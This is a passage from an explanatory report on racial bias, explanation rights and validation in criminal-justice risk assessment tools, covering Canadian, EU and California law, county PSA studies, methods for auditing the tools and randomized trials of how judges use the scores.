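The court held that, if the service wanted to keep using the tools, it must at least study whether and how far they work differently for Indigenous prisoners. An overall validation study would not be enough, as these invented figures show:

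| | Non-Indigenous | Indigenous | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rated high risk and reoffended | 540 | 30 | 570 |
| Share who reoffended | 60% | 30% | 57% |

A study that reported only the last column would make the tool look almost as good for Indigenous prisoners as it is for non-Indigenous prisoners. But an Indigenous prisoner with a high rating would be half as likely to reoffend as a non-Indigenous prisoner with the same rating, and no explanation of his score would reveal this. The court pointed out that a tool could also underestimate risk and put the public in danger.

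Ewert's equality claim failed because the same research was missing. He had shown a risk that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but not that they overestimated those prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. The lack of research had helped him under the law that required the prison service to check its information, but the constitutional guarantee required him to prove unequal treatment. A prisoner can hardly follow up hundreds of other prisoners to find out who reoffended, so a duty on the agency may help him more than a right whose violation he has to prove.

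The court declared that the service had broken the law, but it did not overturn any decision about Ewert or order the service to stop using the tools. He would have had to bring new proceedings to get either. The ruling rests on a Canadian statute, whereas Loomis argued from the general right to due process.

### The European right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, identified in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that implied very good credit. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was false, and asked the EU's highest court what the firm had to tell her.

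In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this duty, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

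This could expose some discrimination. If the firm told CK that she would have passed with a different address, she could ask whether address was a proxy for ethnicity. If it told her that she would have passed had she been a man, she would have evidence that the firm used her sex directly in the score. But if the firm may choose which changes to report, it could mention only her address. The ruling would be much more useful against discrimination if national courts required firms to report the effect of changing each protected attribute they use.

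A summary short enough for CK may also leave out inputs that an auditor would find in the full formula. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the firm to disclose the formula and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The EU judges did not require the firm to give CK that much. National law cannot give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure. If a firm believes that the required information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

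A court or regulator might therefore see evidence that was unavailable to CK, but its task in such a case is to decide what she may know. The right to an explanation also does not require anyone to check whether outcomes differ between groups.

The ruling has limited application in criminal justice. It concerns solely automated decisions, although the court had interpreted that phrase broadly in 2023. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score counts as an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The GDPR also generally does not apply when criminal justice authorities handle data to prevent crime or carry out sentences. A separate EU directive covers that use of data.

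### Article 86 and its uncertain start date

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fits risk scores better, because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. A person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the "main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the law firm DLA Piper, that list includes law enforcement and the administration of justice.

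It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments published that July postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the duties of those who provide or use Annex III systems. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes a narrower postponement that keeps the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 and delays only particular obligations, mainly in the chapter on high-risk systems.

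Article 86 is in a later chapter, so a person could argue that it already applies. An agency could reply that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and that no system will count as high-risk, and so need explaining, until December 2027.

Even when the Article 86 right to an explanation clearly applies, the explanation may contain little about discrimination. The judge who sentenced Loomis said that the COMPAS scores had reinforced his view, and that he had based his decision mainly on the crime, Loomis's history and his record on supervision. That statement might well satisfy Article 86, but it contains nothing about how COMPAS treats different groups.

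### Giving reasons and proving equal treatment

A duty to give reasons helps people contest decisions made about them. It can work without any evidence about groups, as it did in *Green v Towns*, the New York parole case. A claim of unequal treatment requires a comparison, either of the results for one record when the person's race is changed or of many people's results by group.

An agency can compare groups only if it knows which group each person belongs to, but European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and other sensitive characteristics. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, extends this permission to organizations that use the systems, on the grounds that their actions can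 cause bias too. A prison service in the EU could use this permission to run the kind of study that the Canadian court demanded, but Article 86 would not entitle a prisoner to see the results.

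## California's risk tools before and after the cash-bail vote

Canada's highest court required a prison service to study how its tools work for different groups. California's legislature considered a similar requirement for pretrial tools in 2017, while working on a bill to replace cash bail with risk assessment. It dropped most of that requirement before passing the bill, Senate Bill 10, in 2018, then restored much of it a year later in a separate law, Senate Bill 36. Voters rejected Senate Bill 10 in 2020, but Senate Bill 36 remained in force. Counties have since published studies comparing outcomes for people of different races who received the same score from the same public formula.

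### How Senate Bill 10 would have sorted people

Under cash bail, someone who can pay usually waits for trial at home, while someone with the same charge and record who can't pay may wait in jail. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 10* (2018) would have ended this system in October 2019. Most people arrested for misdemeanors would have gone free within 12 hours without a risk assessment. For nearly everyone else, a public agency would have run a risk assessment tool, looked at the charge and the person's record, and assigned the person one of three risk levels.

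| Risk level | What would have happened before the first court hearing |
|---|---|
| Low | The agency released the person without asking a judge |
| Medium | The agency released or held the person under the local court's rules |
| High | The person stayed in jail, and a judge could not order early release |

Even people at low or medium risk were not guaranteed early release, because the law listed a dozen other reasons for the agency to hold someone, such as an arrest for a violent felony. The 21-year-old in the earlier PSA example had another charge pending, which was also on the list, so the agency could not have released him whatever his score.

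At the first hearing, the judge had to release the person unless the prosecutor asked for detention. After such a request, a detention hearing would normally follow within three court days, and the judge had to give "significant weight" to the agency's assessment when deciding whether to jail the person until then. At that hearing, a rating of high risk to public safety could count against the defendant again. If he also had, for example, a serious felony conviction from the past five years, the law presumed that no conditions of release would keep the public safe, and the defense had to rebut that presumption. To detain him until trial, the judge needed clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough.

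A high rating would therefore have kept a person in jail until the first hearing even if a judge disagreed with it, whereas the judge in *Loomis* was free to disregard the COMPAS scores. California law generally allows up to 48 hours before that hearing, not counting Sundays and holidays. If one racial group had received more mistaken high ratings than another under Senate Bill 10, more of its members would have spent that time in jail.

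### The bias tests that lawmakers dropped

The final law allowed courts to use only "validated" tools from a list kept by the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts. Research had to show that a tool was accurate and reliable, and the tool had to "minimize bias". The law did not define bias or set a limit on it. It required the Judicial Council to write rules on what validation involves, how often to repeat it on local populations, and how to find and reduce "implicit bias" in the tools.

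The law would have required courts to report how many people they released or detained at each risk level, but not to break those numbers down by race. It did call for an independent evaluation, by 2024, of its effects by race, gender and income, but only if the legislature provided the money.

The 2017 draft, which the California Legislature replaced in August 2018, was much more specific. It required regular validation studies that tested for "predictive bias" and for disparate results by race, ethnicity and gender, and it required adjustments to the tool if a study found a problem. Counties had to publish each tool's factors and weights and the data behind the studies. The draft also banned race, gender and ten other inputs, several of them likely proxies, such as employment, housing and arrests that had not led to a conviction.

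But the draft also required every tool to be "equally accurate" across groups, which could mean several things. A county could have claimed that a calibrated tool met this requirement, while critics could have cited the tool's unequal error rates as disparate results.

The draft's rules on gender also conflicted. They required tools to be equally accurate for women and men but banned the use of gender, which might be needed to achieve that. In *Improving the California Bail Reform Act*, a short brief from the Stanford Computational Policy Lab, Gerchick, Corbett-Davies and colleagues supported the move away from money bail but asked for changes to the draft. They pointed out that a tool that ignores gender often overestimates women's risk. In the Broward County data, about 50 percent of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men with the same score.

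The Stanford researchers made several other recommendations, and the final law followed few of them:

- They wanted separate scores for missing court and for committing a serious new crime. The final law let a tool combine the two.
- They wanted judges to explain in writing any decision that departed from the tool's recommendation. The final law required reasons for detaining someone, but not for every departure.
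- They wanted counties to report each defendant's race, score, release decision and later outcome. The final law required only totals.

The final law dropped the ban on using gender, along with the bans on every other input, including race. The third recommendation mattered most for detecting unfair treatment, because nobody can calculate a false positive rate by race from the total number of people a court released alone.

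### The supporters, the critics and the vote

Supporters of the change were comparing risk assessment with cash bail, which has its own unequal effects. According to the 2017 draft, 66 percent of the people in California's jails in 2016 were awaiting trial or sentencing. The draft described people who stayed in jail only because they were poor, and who might lose a job or home or plead guilty to something they had not done, a harm that it stated fell disproportionately on people of color. Even a tool with unequal error rates could be an improvement if it led judges to release more people of every race. Governor Gavin Newsom, the state Democratic Party and the Service Employees International Union all supported keeping Senate Bill 10.

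Some of the bill's early allies came to oppose it. The American Civil Liberties Union of California had sponsored an early version, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety (2017), but opposed the final one. Human Rights Watch and the state conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, objected to using algorithms in release decisions and thought the law did too little about racial bias. Human Rights Watch also objected to the wide power the law gave judges to hold people without bail.

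The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the law offered no guidance on how to calculate risk levels and no procedures to prevent discriminatory results. This was partly unfair, because the law assigned the guidance to a panel of four experts and three judges, including at least one expert on bias, and the procedures to the Judicial Council. But EFF was right that the legislature had settled neither question before making the tools mandatory.

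The panel's choice of cutoffs could have affected as many people as the formula itself. *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, by Skog and Lacoe, reports the scores for 9,881 cases in which the defendant was released before trial. On the scale for new arrests, 18 percent had a score of 5 or 6, and 44 percent had a score of 4 or more. Lowering the start of "high risk" from 5 to 4 would have more than doubled the number of cases labeled high risk without changing the formula's weights.

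EFF also warned about proxies for race and gender. When the Judicial Council proposed its first rules, several civil rights groups argued through Koepke, in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, that the rules needed significant changes to protect civil rights and be defensible under the Constitution.

Senate Bill 10 never took effect. The American Bail Coalition, a trade association for the bail industry, which the law would have put out of business, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, Proposition 25. On November 3, 2020, 9,358,226 people (56.41 percent) voted to reject the law and 7,232,380 voted to keep it.

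The result doesn't show whether voters opposed risk scores, because they could only accept or reject the law as a whole. Its opponents included bail agents and a police association as well as Human Rights Watch. People who wanted to keep cash bail had reason to vote no, as did people who wanted to abolish it without using risk scores.

### What Senate Bill 36 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 36* (2019) was a separate law, so it stayed in force after the vote. It doesn't require anyone to use a risk assessment tool, but local agencies that choose to use one before trial must validate it at least every three years, using recent data from their own area if possible. The law defines validation to include measuring "any disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity, so a single accuracy figure for the whole population is not enough.

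Agencies must also publish every item the tool counts, how it scores and weights each one, and the validation studies. Before selecting a tool, an agency must make sure it can publish this information. A vendor that insists on keeping its weights secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS in the *Loomis* case, therefore could not supply a pretrial tool that complies with the law.

The Judicial Council has to publish yearly data on release rates, risk levels and predictive accuracy by race, among other things. It must also report how often judges depart from the tool's recommendation. The table compares these duties with those in the two versions of Senate Bill 10.

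| | 2017 draft of SB 10 | Final SB 10 | SB 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for bias by race | Required | Left to court rules | Required |
| Change a tool that shows bias | Required | Left to court rules | Not required |
| Publish factors and weights | Required | Not required | Required |
| Ban race as an input | Yes | No | No |

The second row shows the main weakness of Senate Bill 36. An agency can find that its tool overestimates the risk of one racial group, publish the finding and keep using the tool unchanged. The law does require the Judicial Council to recommend ways of reducing bias. The recommendations were due in July 2022 and appeared the following January in the Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023).

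The first validation studies were originally due by January 1, 2021, but *Pretrial Release*, the Judicial Council of California's web page on the law, gives a later deadline of July 1, 2021. The council studied four tools, using data from October 2019 to December 2020 for counties with populations ranging from under 10,000 to more than 10 million. Some counties have done more than one study. For example, the Sacramento County Probation Department (2022) published its second study of the PSA, with data up to January 2022.

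### The same formula in San Francisco and Los Angeles

San Francisco and Los Angeles both use the PSA. Its published factors and weights show that it does not use race directly, but they do not show whether a score means the same thing for each racial group.

Skog and Lacoe, researchers at the California Policy Lab, examined bookings in San Francisco from May 2016 to December 2019. Of the 9,881 released cases, 39 percent involved Black defendants, 29 percent white defendants and 24 percent Latinx defendants. The next table shows the share of defendants who attended all their court hearings at each failure-to-appear score except the highest, 6, which had only 330 cases.

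| Failure-to-appear score | All cases | Black | Latinx | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,102 | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| 2 | 2,879 | 58% | 56% | 53% |
| 3 | 2,215 | 52% | 50% | 44% |
| 4 | 1,205 | 49% | 39% | 32% |
| 5 | 1,151 | 34% | 29% | 29% |

At scores of 2, 3 and 4, Black defendants attended all their hearings significantly more often than white defendants with the same score. Black defendants with a 4 also had a better attendance record than white defendants with a 3. Because San Francisco uses the scores to recommend a level of supervision, the tool could lead to closer supervision for a Black defendant than for a white defendant who was more likely to miss court.

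Skog and Lacoe found that the same score on the PSA's scale for new arrests corresponded to about the same likelihood of arrest for each racial group. The failure-to-appear scale overestimated Black defendants' risk of missing court relative to white defendants'. The violence flag instead underestimated Black defendants' relative risk of arrest for violence. Among people without the flag, police arrested 20 percent of Black defendants for a new violent offense, compared with 13 percent of white and Latinx defendants.

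The new-arrest scale was calibrated by race, but it ranked Black defendants less accurately than white defendants. When one Black defendant was arrested again and another was not, the rearrested person had the higher score about 59 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for white defendants was about 63 percent, and chance would give 50 percent. A county that reported only calibration or only ranking accuracy could miss a problem with the other.

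Skog and Lacoe also tested the individual factors. The failure-to-appear scale adds a point for a pending charge, and people with one did miss court more often. But once the researchers accounted for the scale's other factors, a pending charge no longer predicted missed court dates. Anyone can see the point in the points table, but they would need outcome data to learn that it added no useful information in San Francisco. If one racial group had pending charges more often, the extra point would raise that group's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

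Los Angeles County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021) covered March to December 2020 and used the same formula. It compared racial groups only because the sample had at least 1,000 cases and each group had more than 200.

| At the same score | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Missing court | Black defendants missed less often than white defendants at scores 2 to 4 | White defendants missed less often than Black and Hispanic defendants at middle scores |
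| New arrest | No clear difference by race | Black defendants had fewer arrests than white and Hispanic defendants at middle and high scores |
| New violent arrest | Black defendants without the flag had more arrests than white defendants without it | No clear difference from white defendants |

The error on missed court dates ran in opposite directions in the two cities, although the tool used the same factors and weights in both. Nobody could have predicted this from the formula alone. The reversal also shows why Senate Bill 36 calls for local data. Pooling the two cities' data might cancel out the errors and make the tool appear to treat Black and white defendants alike.

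The Los Angeles results for new arrests also depended on the definition of failure. Black defendants with middle or high scores had fewer new arrests and fewer new court filings than white defendants with the same scores, but the two groups did not clearly differ in new convictions. Courts report convictions more slowly and less completely than police report arrests, so gaps in the records may explain why no clear difference appeared.

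The two studies are hard to compare directly. The San Francisco study covered the years before the pandemic, while the Los Angeles study covered its first months, when an emergency policy let many people leave without paying bail or undergoing an assessment. The Los Angeles study also included only cases that finished by the end of 2020. Its records showed missed court dates in 7 percent of cases, whereas 49 percent of the San Francisco defendants missed at least one hearing. A difference this large suggests that the studies covered different populations and perhaps measured different kinds of failure.

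Both studies could follow only people who were released, because someone in jail has little opportunity to miss court or be arrested. In San Francisco, another 3,530 people stayed in jail until their cases ended, and 46 percent of them were Black. Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to remain in jail, but the difference disappeared when Skog and Lacoe compared people with similar scores or recommendations. This makes it less likely that judges' release decisions distorted the comparison by race. The scores could still be unfair because, as the researchers note, unequal policing and prosecution can produce the records that raise them.

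San Francisco based its recommendations on a list of charges as well as the points table. A charge on the list led to closer supervision or a recommendation against release, whatever the score. These overrides changed the recommendation in 26 percent of the released cases and 33 percent of the detained ones. Even a complete explanation of a PSA score would omit the overrides, so someone checking a recommendation for bias would have to examine both the score and the list of charges.

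After seeing the initial findings, the nonprofit that runs the PSA in San Francisco asked Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the tool, for help with changes. Senate Bill 36 did not require it to do so.

### Risk scores after *In re Humphrey*

The 2020 vote left cash bail in place, but the California Supreme Court soon limited it. In *In re Humphrey* (2021), the court held that a judge may not keep people in jail solely because they can't afford bail. The judge must consider what a person can pay and whether other conditions, such as supervision, would be enough. Detention requires clear and convincing evidence that nothing less would protect the public or ensure the person returns to court. The ruling does not require a risk score, but it gives judges a reason to want more information about risk than a list of standard bail amounts provides.

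A high score cannot meet that standard on its own. In San Francisco, 1,139 released cases had the PSA's violence flag, and in 64 percent of them police made no new arrest for a violent offense before the case ended. The PSA's definition of violence is also broad and includes misdemeanor battery. Judges may have kept the more dangerous people in jail, so the figure might be lower if it covered everyone with the flag. Still, the flag does not show whether supervision would work for a particular person, which *Humphrey* requires the judge to consider.

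In 2026 the court returned to the subject in *In re Kowalczyk*, where it considered which parts of the state constitution govern the denial of bail and whether judges may set bail higher than a person can pay. A risk score might help a judge apply the answers to these legal questions, but it can't show what the constitution permits.

### Three tools in prison and on parole

California also uses risk scores after conviction, but for a time its official inventory did not list them. A 2023 law requires the state to list the "high-risk" automated systems that help make important decisions, including criminal justice decisions. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reported that 198 of 204 agencies had replied for 2024 and that none had declared such a system. The corrections department was among those that replied, although Johnson notes that it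 had used COMPAS for at least a decade.

For 2025, the technology department questioned agencies more closely. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* lists six systems in use. Three belong to the corrections department, and the others monitor university exams, detect AI-written assignments and flag possible unemployment fraud. The corrections systems have different jobs:

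| System | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | A person's rehabilitation plan and referrals to programs such as drug treatment; it also informs parole supervision |
| California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | Priority for education, job training and preparation for release; access to community reentry programs; level of parole supervision |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System (PVDTS) | The response to a parole violation; whether to keep someone on parole or discharge them |

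The corrections department describes COMPAS mainly as an assessment of needs. COMPAS combines answers from prisoners, counselors and parole agents on subjects such as substance abuse, work and housing. A high score for substance abuse leads to a referral for treatment. The department's main predictor of reoffending is the CSRA, which estimates the chance of a felony arrest within three years of release to parole. Courts in Broward County used COMPAS to predict reoffending before trial, so the evidence from there doesn't apply directly to California's use of the COMPAS needs scores.

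The CSRA places people at one of five levels based on age, gender and criminal record. The inventory openly states that the tool uses gender directly. People with moderate or high scores often get priority for programs, but people at level 5, the highest, cannot enter the community reentry programs and receive "High Control" supervision on parole. Mistakenly placing someone at level 4 instead of 2 might therefore help them get into a class, while mistakenly placing them at level 5 instead of 4 could keep them out of a reentry program. A researcher would need to look at each level separately to find out whether such mistakes harm one racial group more than another.

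PVDTS also uses the CSRA score. When someone breaks a parole condition, one part of PVDTS combines the score with the seriousness of the violation to recommend one of five levels of response. The other part recommends discharge or continued parole based on the score and facts such as housing, employment and, where relevant, a sex-offense risk score. If the CSRA overestimated risk for one group, that one error could lead to stricter supervision, harsher responses to violations and a longer time on parole for its members. An explanation of the parole recommendation might list the CSRA score as a reason without showing that the score was too high.

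People have little chance to challenge an automated CSRA score. The corrections department says it cannot change a score and that appeals must go to the county that reported the criminal record. An appeal could remove someone else's conviction from a person's record, but it gives the person no way to argue that the score gives an accurate record too much weight.

### What the inventory offers as evidence on bias

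The COMPAS entry has a heading for audits of accuracy, bias and discrimination. Under it, the corrections department says it uses several strategies against technical errors and racial bias, and describes how staff can override a score. The department lists training for the 74-question interview, checks that different staff members get the same result for the same person, and the use of the CSRA as a "second opinion". The entry gives no scores, error rates or program placements by race.

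Overrides can correct errors that a counselor can see, such as the department's example of a high score caused by a very old crime. Like the judge's discretion in *Loomis*, they are much less useful against racial bias in the tool. They could also create a disparity if staff granted them more readily to one group. The department could check for this by publishing how many scores staff raised and lowered for each racial group. It already produces a report on overrides in both directions for parole violations, but the inventory includes none of that report's figures.

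Training and consistency checks can keep answers from depending on how each interviewer asks a question, but they don't remove the influence of policing on those answers. COMPAS, for example, considers crime in a person's family. Two well-trained interviewers could agree exactly on how many of a man's relatives have been arrested, and that number could still reflect how heavily police patrol the neighborhood where his family lives.

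The second opinion is weak evidence too, because the two tools measure different things. Someone with a long record and no drug problem should have a high CSRA score and a low COMPAS substance abuse score, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that either tool is wrong. Agreement wouldn't prove fairness, since both tools could overestimate the same group's risk.

The department says it periodically commissions independent validation studies of COMPAS, but the entry doesn't name any or report their results. It instead cites a RAND Corporation report on prison assessment tools in general, which the department says does not directly compare COMPAS with the CSRA. For the CSRA, it cites a completed revalidation by the University of California, Irvine, but again gives no results by race. The studies may contain such results, but readers can't tell from the inventory.

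The inventory law exempts the courts and does not cover counties, so the tools that courts and county agencies use before trial do not appear in the inventory. Senate Bill 36 covers many of those tools, but it applies only before trial and so does not cover state prisons. A defendant in San Francisco can look up how often people of his race with his PSA score returned to court. If he later goes to state prison, he can learn from the inventory that staff can override his COMPAS score, but not whether the scores are equally accurate for prisoners of his race.

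## Testing a risk tool directly

California's inventory doesn't give prisoners any figures by race, but an agency could produce them. Each of the three meanings of "not biased" has its own test, and a tool can pass one and fail another.

| Claim | Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| No direct use of race | Change only race in a record and compare the two scores | The tool itself or its full formula |
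| No reliance on proxies | Predict race from the permitted inputs, then remove or adjust the revealing ones and rebuild the tool | Each person's inputs and race, and the data behind the tool |
| No outcome disparity | Compare errors and calibration between groups | Each person's score, race and later outcome |

### Changing race, then guessing it

A tester can check whether a risk tool uses race or sex directly by changing only that entry and comparing the scores, much as the résumé experiments changed only the name. Most risk tools always give the same score for the same entries, so a single changed score proves direct use. A tool with no entry for race passes the race test automatically. The test is more informative for sex, which California's CSRA uses openly, because the change in the score shows how much sex counts for that person.

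To look for proxies, an auditor trains a separate model to predict each person's race from the tool's permitted inputs. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 people in Group A and 300 of 1,000 in Group B had a prior arrest. Predicting Group A for everyone with an arrest and Group B for everyone else would be right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. The model should account for combinations of inputs, because one that only adds up each input's separate effect would miss a proxy like the earlier pairing of housing and working hours.

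If race can be guessed from the inputs, they contain information about race, but the tool may give them little weight. The auditor therefore removes or adjusts the suspect inputs, rebuilds the tool and measures again. For example, if ignoring minor arrests narrows the gap in high-risk ratings from 30 points to 15 and barely affects accuracy, the agency has little reason to keep counting them. If accuracy falls sharply, someone has to decide, without a test to settle it, whether better predictions justify the wider gap. Removing one input at a time may also achieve little, because the rebuilt tool can rely on others, as the income network did after it stopped using sex.

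### How many people an audit needs

A comparison of error rates needs enough people to distinguish a real gap from chance. Suppose the false positive rate is 30 percent in one group and 35 percent in another. An auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap (the test's power) and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

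n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.30)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The result is about 1,370 people in each group who did not reoffend, since the false positive rate is calculated only from them. If 40 percent of released people reoffend, the auditor needs records on nearly 2,300 people in each group.

The number of people a test needs depends heavily on the size of the gap. Detecting a gap like the 21 points in Broward County requires fewer than 80 people per group, while detecting a gap of 2.5 points requires about 5,400. ProPublica had 1,795 Black and 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, enough to detect a five-point gap. Los Angeles County set its minimum at 200 cases per racial group. With 200 people per group who did not reoffend, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only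 if the gap is about 13 points or more.

A small county that reports "no significant difference" may still have a large disparity. Publishing the range of gaps consistent with its data would be more informative. Checking calibration requires data on even more people, because the auditor has to compare the groups separately at each score.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

An auditor can't know whether someone in jail would have reoffended if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, since the judge's decision selects whose outcome becomes known. Suppose a tool has rated 1,000 people in one group (the numbers are invented):

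| | Rated high risk | Rated low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Released, reoffended | 80 | 60 |
| Released, did not reoffend | 120 | 440 |
| Kept in jail | 300 | 0 |

Among released people, the false positive rate is 21 percent (120 of 560). The true rate, which also counts people in jail, is 49 percent (420 of 860) if none of those in jail would have reoffended, and 21 percent if all of them would have. The records are consistent with any rate in between, and the range is usually wider for groups that judges jail more often.

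A randomized experiment can avoid part of this problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a random half of first hearings came with a PSA score and recommendation. The judge could release the person on a signature alone or require cash bail. Suppose each half has 100 people, and 70 of them would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. If the judge releases 50 of those 70 on a signature without the PSA and 53 with it, the number who receive cash bail unnecessarily falls from 20 to 17. Nobody knows how many of the 100 would actually stay out of trouble, but the fall would still be 3 if that number were 65 or 80, because random assignment makes the two halves alike on average.

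Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests and found that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. They also calculated the best and worst possible results of following the PSA's recommendations automatically, and found that doing so would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, especially for nonwhite people. In the half of cases decided without the PSA, the tool would have recommended cash bail 36.5 percent of the time, while the judge required it 25.2 percent of the time. Part of the excess may come from the county's own grid for turning scores into recommendations, since a more lenient grid could recommend less bail from the same scores.

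### When the outcome has the same bias as the score

Most audits count a new arrest as reoffending, so their results depend on policing. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each group commit another crime, and police arrest half of those offenders in Group A but only 30 percent in Group B. The audit will then count 200 reoffenders in Group A and 120 in Group B. A tool that gives everyone in Group A a 20 percent risk and everyone in Group B a 12 percent risk will look perfectly calibrated, although both groups reoffended at the same rate.

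Measuring a different outcome can help. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, counted only new charges that ended in conviction. This outcome still depends on police, because someone they never arrest is unlikely to be convicted. Missed court dates depend less on police, because the courts record them.

Some civil rights groups argue that risk tools should be abolished because they always rely on records shaped by unequal policing. Wang and colleagues reply that bail and sentencing guidelines use the same records. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that judges without a tool would avoid the problem, but it does not make an audit based on arrests better evidence of equal treatment.

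### What judges do with the score

Even a tool that passes every test may leave unequal decisions in place. Dane County introduced the PSA partly out of concern about racial disparities. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the outcome of the county's trial, which randomized cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed them for two years.

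The PSA moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, signature releases fell from 58 to 45 percent, and cash bail of $500 or less rose from 19 to 30 percent. But 28 percent of people in the PSA half were accused of new crimes before their cases ended, compared with 27 percent in the other half. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not change significantly.

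Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The scores did a poor job of separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to deter misconduct in only about 5 percent of people. Small effects may also have gone undetected. With the 1,891 cases in the interim data, a change from 27 percent would have to be at least about 6 percentage points for a trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

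The same tool can push decisions in opposite directions in different places. In Dane County it was harsher than the judge, but in a trial in four Utah counties it was far more lenient than the judges. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that when the PSA recommended release without bail, Utah judges who had not seen the recommendation released defendants without bail about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent for judges who had seen it. The Utah judges decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyers.

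Imai and colleagues also argue that a risk score provides only part of what a judge needs to know. It estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing, but not whether bail would change that outcome. Bail might prevent one person from reoffending and have no effect on another with the same high score. An audit of the score alone cannot show whether bail benefits either of them.

An audit that examines only risk scores can miss a change in how judges use them. Kentucky's 2011 points table, reproduced in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), rated defendants low, moderate or high risk. In June of that year, a law began recommending no cash bail for people at low or moderate risk, without changing how they were scored. Before the law, judges had released only 32 percent of these people without cash bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases just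 below and just above the high-risk cutoff, before and after the law. She estimates that the recommendation by itself increased no-cash-bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent for people near the cutoff. She attributes this to judges expecting less of the blame if they follow a recommendation and the person reoffends.

The change did not benefit everyone equally. In an earlier version of the study, Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Judges made these decisions after the tool had produced its score, so no explanation of the score could include the disparity. Differences between counties can also create a statewide disparity. Wang and colleagues report that a 2018 study found white defendants in Kentucky benefited more from risk assessment overall than Black defendants did, but both groups saw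 similar increases in release within the same county. An auditor should therefore compare people within counties as well as across the state.

Following a risk tool's recommendations more closely might sometimes reduce racial disparities in detention. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that judges who usually followed release recommendations freed more than three times as many people as judges who seldom did. Defendants assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate, and racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. Judges in New York City could have followed recommendations much more often. The city's tool recommended release without bail for 79 percent of people charged with violent felonies from 2021 to 2023, and judges granted it to 25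 percent, according to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025).

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. It found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

### Rudin's case for readable models

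Cynthia Rudin, the Duke University computer scientist whose group studied the COMPAS age curve, thinks agencies should avoid models that need post-hoc explanations. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a rule list that a computer learned from the Broward County data. It takes the first rule that applies:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
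2. If the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. If the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The software, called CORELS, searches for the list that minimizes

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

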